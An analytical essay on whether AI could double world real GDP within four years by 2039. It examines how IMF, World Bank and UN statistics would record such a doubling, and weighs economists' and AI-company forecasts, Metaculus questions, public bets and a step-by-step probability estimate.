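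A real yield above 5% would be worth taking seriously as a sign of an acceleration if central banks were not causing it, but low yields are weak evidence against one. Investment and revenue are better early indicators, because companies cannot automate much of the world's work without buying the machines to do it.

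## How would we know that a four-year doubling had happened?

If world output more than doubled by a wide margin, official statistics would clearly show it, though not until the year after the four years ended. A doubling by a small margin would be harder to confirm, because the result could depend on how statisticians convert currencies and weight prices. The statistics could also miss much of what AI changed, since free services and unpaid work at home hardly count towards GDP.

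### Who adds up the world's output?

National statistics offices estimate each country's output, and three international organisations combine the results. The table shows when each organisation would publish a full-year figure for 2039, the last year that counts, if it kept to its present schedule.

| Organisation | How it combines countries | Figure for 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Averages growth rates, with weights at PPP or market rates | January to April 2040 |
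| World Bank | Adds up output in dollars at one year's exchange rates | July 2040 |
| United Nations | Adds up output in dollars at one year's exchange rates | Around the end of 2040 |

The dates follow the release patterns in the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) and the UN Statistics Division's *National Accounts Main Aggregates Database*.

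The World Bank publishes a world GDP total in constant dollars. According to its *How can I rescale a series to a different base year?*, it converts each country's inflation-adjusted output into dollars at a single year's exchange rates and then adds up the countries. This leaves each country's growth rate unchanged. The IMF doesn't publish a constant-dollar total, so anyone using its data to check for a doubling has to compound four annual growth rates.

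Agreement among the three organisations would be weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three rely mainly on the same national accounts. An error in US GDP, for example, would appear in every total. The UN also uses IMF and World Bank figures to fill gaps where countries have not reported, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Methodology for the National Accounts Main Aggregates Database*.

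All three also revise their figures. In calm times the changes are small. The IMF's 2026 estimates of world growth in 2025, for example, range only from 3.4% to 3.5%. Early figures would probably be less reliable in a boom. First estimates can change a lot, as when quarterly US productivity growth was recently revised from 3.6% to 4.9%. If revisions took one percentage point off world growth in each of the four years, an apparent doubling would become a rise of 93%, so a first estimate close to 100% would be weak evidence of whether GDP had doubled.

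### When PPP and market rates disagree

High-income countries produced 46% of world output at PPP in 2021, according to the World Bank. At market exchange rates, the gap described earlier raises their share to about 62%. Suppose that AI multiplied their output by 2.5 in four years, while output in the rest of the world grew by only 20%. World output would then multiply by

0.62 × 2.5 + 0.38 × 1.2 = 2.01 at market rates, and

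0.46 × 2.5 + 0.54 × 1.2 = 1.80 at PPP.

World output doubles at market exchange rates but falls well short of doubling at PPP, although both measures use the same national growth rates. If the poorer countries instead multiplied their output by 2.7 while rich countries grew by 20%, world output would double at PPP but rise only 77% at market rates.

Even two measures that use market exchange rates could disagree. The IMF's alternative growth rate weights countries by their average dollar GDP over three years, so the weights lag behind a boom. In the first example, if all countries had been growing at 3% beforehand and relative prices stayed the same, the IMF's method would show a rise of about 97% instead of 101%.

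The choice between PPP and market exchange rates would matter less for a boom confined to China. China's share of world output in 2021 was 18.9% at PPP and 18.5% at market rates, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (*The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021*).

GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) is a better measure of how much the world produces than GDP at market exchange rates, but the price comparisons behind it are less certain than exchange rates. A doubling on both measures would be much more convincing than a doubling on either alone.

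### How much should cheap AI count?

Real output adds together different things, such as haircuts and computing, so statisticians have to weight each one, normally by its price. This causes trouble when one price collapses.

Suppose that a sector accounts for 2% of spending and quadruples its real output every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. At the prices of the starting year, total output after t years is

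0.98 + 0.02 × 4^t.

This reaches 2 after 2.8 years, so growth in a sector that began as 2% of the economy has doubled the total. But buyers would be unlikely to keep paying the original price for so much more of the same thing. If the price falls by three-quarters each year, the sector's share of spending stays at 2%.

A chain-linked index updates its price weights every year. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the formula for the ideal case of continuous updating, in which growth is the average of all goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose a sector with 2% of spending quadruples its output every year. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the sector adds 0.02 × 138.6, or about 2.8 log points a year, to measured growth.

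Actual statistics update their weights less often, which makes a large difference here. The US national accounts use a Fisher index, which is the geometric average of growth measured at last year's prices and growth measured at this year's.

| Price weights | Growth per year | Rise over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year's prices throughout | 6% in year one, 170% in year four | 510% |
| Last year's prices | 6.0% | 26% |
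| Fisher index | 3.7% | 16% |
| Continuously updated | 2.8% | 12% |

With continuous updating, the sector would need about an eighth of all spending to double output in four years by itself.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives a simpler example. An economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, each costing $1 a unit. A new technique raises brass output to 15 units and cuts the price of brass to 10 cents. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36%. A Fisher index would show a rise of 102%, so whether this economy has doubled depends on which index is used.

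Most rich countries now use chain-linked figures. The United States switched in 1996, and the international handbook for national accounts favors chaining for long series, according to a comment on Wentworth's essay. Other countries still value output at one year's prices for several years, and the IMF's Statistical Appendix lists which countries use chaining. The World Bank and UN totals mix the two methods because they fix the exchange rates between countries but mostly use each country's own method for prices.

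Chaining seems better than using base-year prices for judging a doubling. In Trammell's example, if the oceans turned into orange juice, output at base-year prices would rise enormously, though the main effect would be free orange juice for people at the beach.

Wentworth concludes, more worryingly, that measured growth could stay smooth through a huge jump in AI because the index would give little weight to whatever became cheap. Another commenter replies that a product keeps its weight if people still badly want more of it, since its price then falls slowly. That is a good defence of chaining for existing products, but not for new ones.

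### What might look like a doubling?

A doubling is easier after a deep slump because part of the growth is recovery. If output fell 20% and then doubled in four years, it would end only 60% above its earlier peak.

Changes in the national accounts can also look like growth. Statisticians sometimes find that an economy is larger than they thought, for example because earlier surveys missed many small businesses. If they corrected only the latest years, output would seem to jump. The 32% jump in Maddison's South Korean figures for 1971 may be a break of this kind. The UN avoids such jumps by taking a year covered by both the old and new accounts and scaling the older figures by the ratio of new to old output in that year.

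PPP estimates change too. The 2021 price comparison came out on 30 May 2024 with revised results for 2017, according to the United Nations. The World Bank says methods had also changed, including how Asian and Pacific countries compared housing costs. A fair test would use the same set of PPP estimates for all four years. Accidentally switching from market rates to PPP would distort the result much more. *Results of global international comparisons of GDP based on purchasing power parities*, from the Belarusian statistics office Belstat, gives world output in 2021 as $96.2 trillion at exchange rates and $152.4 trillion at PPP, so the switch alone would add 58%.

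Official exchange rates can be badly wrong as well. The UN's methodology describes a country whose output per person appeared to rise from $549 in 1979 to $11,300 in 1987 and then fall to $663 in 1990, because its official exchange rate did not adjust enough for hyperinflation. The UN's corrected figure for 1987 was $740. Constant-dollar series mostly avoid this problem because they use one year's exchange rates for all years. But if a country's rate was distorted in that year, the country would have the wrong weight in world GDP throughout the series.

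### Could AI companies inflate GDP by trading with each other?

Trade between AI companies would not by itself inflate GDP, because GDP counts only value added. If two AI companies each paid the other $1 trillion for services that they used up within the year, their combined sales and combined purchases would both rise by $2 trillion, so GDP would stay the same.

Chips are different because companies use them for several years. A data centre's purchase of new chips counts as investment, which is part of GDP. GDP includes the chips only once, even if they passed through several companies on the way to the data centre.

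Output could therefore double through investment alone, as in the earlier example where investment rises fivefold and consumption does not grow. GDP would genuinely have doubled, though most people might not feel any richer.

A doubling of GDP could exaggerate how much the world had gained, because GDP does not subtract depreciation. Suppose output starts at 100 and depreciation at 15, so net output is 85. If output doubles to 200 but a huge stock of short-lived chips raises depreciation to 80, net output rises to 120, an increase of only 41%.

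*Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, by Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf, compares the usual Fisher index of GDP with two measures in units of consumption, one of which subtracts depreciation. Growth in the postwar United States differed considerably depending on the measure. The difference could be much larger in a boom based on chips, so if investment led the doubling, we would also need a figure for net output.

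### What could the statistics miss?

AI might make people much better off without doubling measured output. If an AI tutor is free, for example, the lessons themselves add nothing to consumer spending. Trammell describes a project called GDP-B that tries to measure such benefits by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free service. These surveys could show that a low growth figure had missed something important, but they would measure something broader than GDP.

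GDP also leaves out unpaid household work. A meal counts towards GDP if a restaurant cooks and sells it, but at home only the ingredients count. A household robot would add to GDP when a family bought it, but its cooking, cleaning and care would not. If families used robots instead of paying for these services, measured output could fall. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura have proposed an expanded measure that includes home production.

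A deeper problem is that new products can lower measured growth even when they make people better off. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows only 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. They have as much food as before and music as well, yet GDP ends up lower than it would have been without the invention.

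In Trammell's most extreme example, the output of one product after another becomes infinite. By the time each product becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer, scarcer ones, so GDP keeps growing at a constant 400% a year. The example proves that technology could advance explosively without GDP growth accelerating, but not that this is likely. In Trammell's central case for a fully automated world, GDP grows far faster than it does today.

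Statistical agencies might also stop publishing data. The US government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing a consumer price index for October 2025, according to Macrobond's *Fortnightly Data Additions* (2026). A war or political collapse could interrupt the figures for much longer, and measured growth would then depend partly on how statisticians filled the gap.

The method in the World Bank's *Methodologies* in effect gives countries with missing data the same growth rate as the countries that report. Suppose countries producing three-quarters of world output doubled theirs in four years, while the rest went unreported and grew by 10% over the whole period. The World Bank would then show a doubling, although world output had risen by only 78%. As a last resort, the UN assumes that a missing country's recent trend continues, which could hide a real doubling.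 If every country doubled its output in four years, but a quarter of world output went unreported and the UN assumed it grew by 3% a year, the UN's total would rise by only 78%.

Both organisations would look for other information before estimating missing figures, and both limit how much they will estimate. The World Bank usually makes no estimate if more than a third of the data is missing. The IMF normally requires data covering 90% of a group's output, though its staff can estimate figures for missing countries.

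### Is GDP the wrong thing to watch?

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output is a poor measure of AI's importance, however well statisticians record it. He is concerned with the "point of no return", after which people can do little to reduce the danger from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

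For example, an AI system that cost $1 million a day to run could be worth the price to a political faction seeking power, but it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the world economy also requires new products and factories, which may take longer than winning a political struggle. Governments might keep their best systems secret, or AI might help someone cause a catastrophe before it made anyone much richer.

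Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though world output had barely begun to accelerate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that growth was already speeding up, citing estimates that world population growth rose from 0.18% a year in the period before 1700 to 0.41% between 1700 and 1820. Early population figures are too unreliable for the exact timing to support either side much. Kokotajlo concedes that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would probably accelerate there first.

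Christiano, who proposed the four-year threshold, was not persuaded either. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return because companies will be able to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies. These products could transform the economy in the months or years before substantially better systems arrive.

In the first comment on Kokotajlo's post, however, Matthew Barnett cites research showing that major new technologies can reduce output at first, while businesses pay to reorganise around them.

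Kokotajlo argues convincingly against waiting for GDP growth to accelerate before preparing for dangerous AI. Christiano's reply gives a reason to expect some economic warning, but not enough reason to rely on getting it.

### What would be convincing evidence?

Two independent estimates should show world output at least twice its highest level in any year up to the start of the four-year window, so that recovery from a slump would not count. One estimate could be the World Bank's constant-dollar total. The other should draw on evidence beyond the national accounts behind that total. Researchers could build it from tax records, company accounts and trade data for the largest economies, where most of the growth would occur in almost any doubling.

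Physical data should then be consistent with a doubling. Under the earlier efficiency assumptions, doubling output would take roughly 63–84% more energy. If electricity use rose by only 25% over the four years, output per unit of electricity would have to grow about 12.5% a year, which would need a very good explanation.

Data on freight and materials would be most useful for checking an investment boom. If the accounts showed a fivefold increase in construction and machinery, shipments of steel, copper and cement should rise steeply too. They need not rise much if most of the growth came from software or better medical care. Weak physical data would therefore be a reason to investigate but would not prove that GDP had failed to double. Trammell suggests energy use only as a measure of how quickly civilisation uses up its resources, and doubts that any single number can measure progress in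 general.

Existing forecasting questions require much less evidence. Barnett's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* uses the usual threshold for explosive growth, adjusted for inflation, and can be resolved with a figure from the World Bank, the IMF, the UN or another highly credible institution. The rules do not specify whether to use PPP or market exchange rates, or first or revised estimates. Barnett can exclude sources he considers unreliable, which might prevent an absurd result but leaves close cases to his judgement.

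WilliamKiely's question about a doubling before 2050 is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050, before any of the three organisations would normally publish a full-year figure for 2049. If the doubling depended on the 2049 figure, the question would have to stay open for several more months.

Moll and Imas chose a simpler test for a bet on AI and growth: whether US output per person grows by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This avoids the problems of currency conversion and countries with missing data, but it cannot show whether world GDP has doubled.

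A question about 2040 could avoid most disputes by specifying the data series, the exchange rates and a cutoff date for revisions. The end of 2041 would be a reasonable cutoff, because by then all three organisations should have published their 2039 figures and revised them at least once.

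## What do economists, forecasters and AI companies expect?

Most economists expect growth to stay close to its recent rate even if AI becomes far more capable, while many people at AI companies expect it to become several times faster. The forecast closest to the 2040 question comes from Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050, but only 92 people had contributed. Much of the gap between high and low forecasts comes from disagreement about how much growth very capable AI would cause.

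### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed survey so far, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

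Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

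In these scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and firms might still be slow to use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The table shows median forecasts of annual US growth. "AI experts" combines people from AI companies and policy research. The last two columns give the average probability each group put on growth above 10% a year in 2045–49.

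| Group | Growth, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10%, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

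Growth of 3.5% a year would raise output by 15% in four years. AI experts were the most optimistic group, but even their median 90th-percentile forecast, assuming rapid progress, was 9.3% a year in 2045–49, which would raise output by 43% in four years. A few experts forecast growth well above 10%.

Economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters. Their growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 was higher than eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. But they expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to offset much of the benefit of better AI.

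The survey covered 2025–29 and 2045–49, so it left out the years that matter most for a doubling by 2039. Growth could surge in the 2030s and subside before 2045, but the economists' written reasons suggest that few expected this. A bigger concern is that the survey prominently displayed historical growth data, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept the forecasts too close to past growth. They also awarded prizes for the best explanations, so respondents had no financial reason to get the numbers right.

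### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Economists might expect slow growth because they doubt that AI will improve much, and if so, better AI should change their minds. Or they might expect slow growth even with extremely capable AI, in which case only faster growth or a better economic argument would persuade them.

The economist Tom Cunningham favours the first explanation, concluding that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates by economists and institutions. Twelve put AI's contribution to annual growth at 2.8 percentage points or less. In the other two, growth reaches about 18% and 30% a year.

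Both high estimates come from models in which AI eventually does all human work. The 30% comes from *GATE*, and the 18% comes from a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take 20 years to automate everything. If full automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years. This fits Cunningham's view, since very fast growth appears only in models that assume very capable AI. However, *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, so people who build such models may not fully believe the results.

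Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They split the total variance in economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts for 2025–29 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
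| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Of the disagreement between economists, 98% is about growth within a given scenario. The results for 2045–49 are almost the same.

The 0.3% is small partly because economists expect AI progress to make little difference to growth. Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. If an economist moved ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their expected growth would rise by only about 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 20%, the same change would add 1.8 points. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress could therefore matter a great deal among people who think capable AI would transform growth.

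The scenarios are also broad enough that one economist might imagine robots that cost about as much as human workers, while another imagines robots that cost a tenth as much. Their forecasts would then differ partly because they imagined different AI, but the difference would be counted as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small, because respondents' written explanations mostly described similar technology. But most respondents could explain their forecasts without specifying the price of a robot, which could determine whether output doubles.

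Even so, economists who had to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030 still expected growth of only 3.5% two decades later. Doubts about AI progress cannot easily explain such low forecasts. Respondents to another survey, in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

Anthropic's survey gives Cunningham some support. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by then. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.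 Staff and the public may therefore reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different beliefs about AI.

The survey covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Anthropic's economic model gives median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% based on the public's answers and 17.1% based on the staff's. Four years at 17.1% would raise US output by 88%.

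The model calculates these figures from respondents' beliefs about AI, so they are not the respondents' own growth forecasts. Because it applies the same economics to everyone, we can't tell from them whether staff and the public disagree about economics. When Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.4% for 2025–29, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress. Either people underestimate how much growth their beliefs about AI imply, or the model overestimates it.

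Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests a third explanation, which is that the two sides may start from different assumptions about how much the world can change. This could be why they have remained far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. An economist who starts from two centuries of steady US growth needs much stronger evidence to expect a break from that trend than someone who starts from the recent history of AI. That would explain why some people change their forecasts so little when they learn more about AI.

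The economic disagreement seems at least as important to the prospect of a four-year doubling as the disagreement about AI. More capable models would settle the economic disagreement only if people could also see them raising output.

### What do people at AI companies predict?

Several prominent people in AI have predicted growth far above any of the economists' forecasts, and Moll and Imas quote three of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

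Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's advice. He has also predicted US growth of about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). People can check that prediction much sooner. The table compares these predictions with two more cautious ones.

| Who | Prediction | Rise in output if it lasted four years |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more | 186% or more |
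| Amodei | 10–15% a year | 46–75% |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | 17–22% |
| Musk, for 2027 | About 4% | 17% |
| Gad Levanon, economist | 3–4% a year through 2031 | 13–17% |

Even the top of Amodei's range is too low for a four-year doubling. Douglas's advice is harder to interpret. Moll and Imas take it to mean a doubling every year, but whether it implies a four-year doubling depends on the number of doublings. Two evenly spaced doublings in ten years would take five years each, with growth of 15% a year. Three would take three years and four months each, which is fast enough.

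Estimates from within one company can also differ widely. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said at Harvard in September 2026 that current models, used as they are now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US productivity growth. He expects companies to go through a costly period of reorganisation first. Amodei's prediction is compatible with McCrory's estimate because it concerns much better AI, but only McCrory's smaller figure comes from data on how people use AI today.

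In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the IMF and World Bank's annual meeting that US output could grow from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that this sounded "very outlandish" and argued that such growth would require new industries and inventions. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) describes the increase as nearly a doubling, but it is 47%.

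The figure matches Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which U.S. GDP reaches $44.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). In the modest scenario, it reaches $34.1 trillion. Anthropic doesn't assign a probability to either scenario, so $44 trillion is a possible outcome in its model, not the company's central forecast.

EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) contrasts Clark's remark with a new result from the Forecasting Research Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the March survey. In each group the institute questioned, about 80% thought the world would look little different by the end of 2030. Because the question was about how the world would look, the result doesn't provide a growth forecast to compare with Clark's.

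Growth that looks ordinary in 2030 would not rule out a four-year doubling of world real GDP by 2039. If the growth rate doubled every two years, the acceleration could begin as late as 2032.

### What do forecasting sites and bets imply?

In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast on WilliamKiely's question about a four-year doubling before 2050 was 34%, with 91 forecasters. By late October 2025 it had risen to 43%, with 92 forecasters. Since the total grew by only one, the rise mostly reflects existing forecasters revising their forecasts or Metaculus weighting them differently. The October figure is more than a year old.

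The 2050 deadline allows ten more years than the 2040 question, so the probability for 2040 must be lower than 43%. If the 43% were spread evenly over windows ending between 2030 and 2049, half of it, about 21%, would fall before 2040.

Another Metaculus forecast gives a slightly higher answer. In October 2025, 163 forecasters put the median date for transformative AI at May 2042, with the middle half of the forecast running from April 2031 to January 2069. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 36% chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 and 53% by the end of 2045. Under Cotra's rule that output doubles within four years of transformative AI, those are the deadlines for its arrival if output is to double by 2039 or 2049. Scaling the 43% down by the ratio of 36 to 53 gives about a 29% chance of a doubling by 2039.

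Neither conversion is precise, but both suggest that these forecasters would give the 2040 question a probability of roughly 20–30%, far higher than the economists' answers imply. Metaculus attracts people who follow AI closely. Its forecasters also have little incentive to be careful on this question, because nobody will score it for decades.

Bets at least cost something if they are wrong. In August 2026 Moll bet that US output per person would not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the stakes:

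| Side | People and stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
| No fast growth | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $1 to win $4, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. In principle, its members must believe the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho must believe it is lower. But if the fast-growth side wins, it will be paid in a suddenly much richer world, where the money would be worth less to its members. People who expect a boom might therefore demand even better odds, so the stakes are only a rough guide to the probability either side has in mind.

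EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes the wager in November with different stakes, $80,000 against $20,000, but the same odds. In that account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joins the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson backs Moll's. Hanson's work on growth phases suggested that output might one day double within months, so he may doubt a boom by 2033 without ruling out a later one.

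Moll could win the bet and world output could still double before 2040. If the acceleration began in 2032, world growth might be only about 4% in 2033. US growth might be faster, but it could easily stay below 15% until the bet ended.

Matthew Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders runs longer and covers the whole world. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any single year before 2043. He also wins if the world's primary energy use makes a similar jump. The energy condition protects him if official output figures miss a boom, but it would not help if the growth came mostly from software. The bet's later deadline makes its terms easier to meet than a four-year doubling by 2039, but its higher growth threshold makes them harder to meet, so the bet is weak evidence about the chance of such a doubling.

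### Who has a stake in the answer?

AI companies have an interest in high forecasts. They need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and many of their staff own shares. Musk controls an AI company, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on AI. Warnings of enormous change can also help a company by making its product seem important.

Moll and Imas suggest a more innocent reason for high forecasts, which is that people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. The Anthropic survey makes this plausible, since Anthropic staff said on average that AI could do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, while employed US adults said 28%. Programmers and AI researchers work in one of the fields where AI has improved fastest, so their experience may be a poor guide to construction or nursing, though it may still help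 predict what AI will soon do in other office jobs.

Economists have interests too, though their financial stakes are usually smaller. Many have built their careers on models of steady growth, and an academic who predicts explosive growth may look foolish if it doesn't happen. Moll and Ho also stand to lose $240,000.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded Karger and colleagues' survey. The foundation had earlier published Davidson's report on explosive growth, and Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, who helped write the survey, have studied how AI might cause such growth. If these interests had influenced the results, we would expect the forecasts to be higher. This makes the low forecasts somewhat more credible, although it does not remove the problem of respondents relying too heavily on past growth.

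### How to build an estimate from its parts

The surveys and bets cover different countries, dates and growth rates. One way to combine them is to divide the 2040 question into four steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

1. AI and robots can do most human work by about 2033.
2. World growth then eventually reaches 18.9% a year.
3. It rises soon enough for output to double by 2039.
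4. Official statistics record the doubling.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that all four steps happen:

P = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

The table shows this calculation for an imaginary sceptic and an imaginary optimist. The inputs are illustrative, not survey results. The last two columns show how each person's result changes if they adopt the other's view on a single step.

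| Step | Sceptic | Optimist | Sceptic's total with the optimist's view on this step | Optimist's total with the sceptic's view on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI in time | 20% | 80% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Acceleration, given such AI | 5% | 70% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Fast enough for 2039 | 20% | 60% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Recorded in the statistics | 90% | 95% | 0.2% | 30% |
| **All four** | **0.2%** | **32%** | | |

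The sceptic's 20% probability of capable AI is slightly above the 14% that economists gave to rapid progress by 2030, because it allows about three more years. The sceptic's 5% for acceleration equals the economists' probability of US growth above 10% in the rapid scenario. This is generous in one respect, because the required growth rate is almost twice as high and applies to the whole world. The optimist's 70% is higher than the 58% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to growth of 30% within 15 years of human-level AI. The probabilities for the last two steps are guesses.

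The second step matters most, accounting for a 14-fold difference between the two totals, compared with fourfold for AI progress and threefold for timing. The optimist's estimate would fall from 32% to 2.3% if they accepted the sceptic's economics and kept every other belief. Measurement hardly matters unless output only just doubles.

This ranking partly depends on how we define capable AI. If the first step required robots that were far cheaper than human workers and easy to build in large numbers, that step would be less likely, but an acceleration would be much more likely to follow it. Some of the disagreement would then be about technology rather than economics. Because of such differences in definition, Cunningham may disagree with Karger and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest.

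Breaking a forecast into steps can also make it too low. People may forget that each probability should assume success in the earlier steps. For example, a world that had automated most work by 2033 would probably have built many of the factories needed for a fast acceleration. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as a doubling that begins when AI can do only half of human work. Adding a 2% chance of a doubling by another route would barely change the optimist's estimate but would make the sceptic's about 12 times as high.

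A reader unsure which set of inputs to trust can average the two totals, weighted by confidence in each. With 90% confidence in the sceptic's inputs and 10% in the optimist's, the average is 3.4%, nearly all of which comes from the optimist's total.
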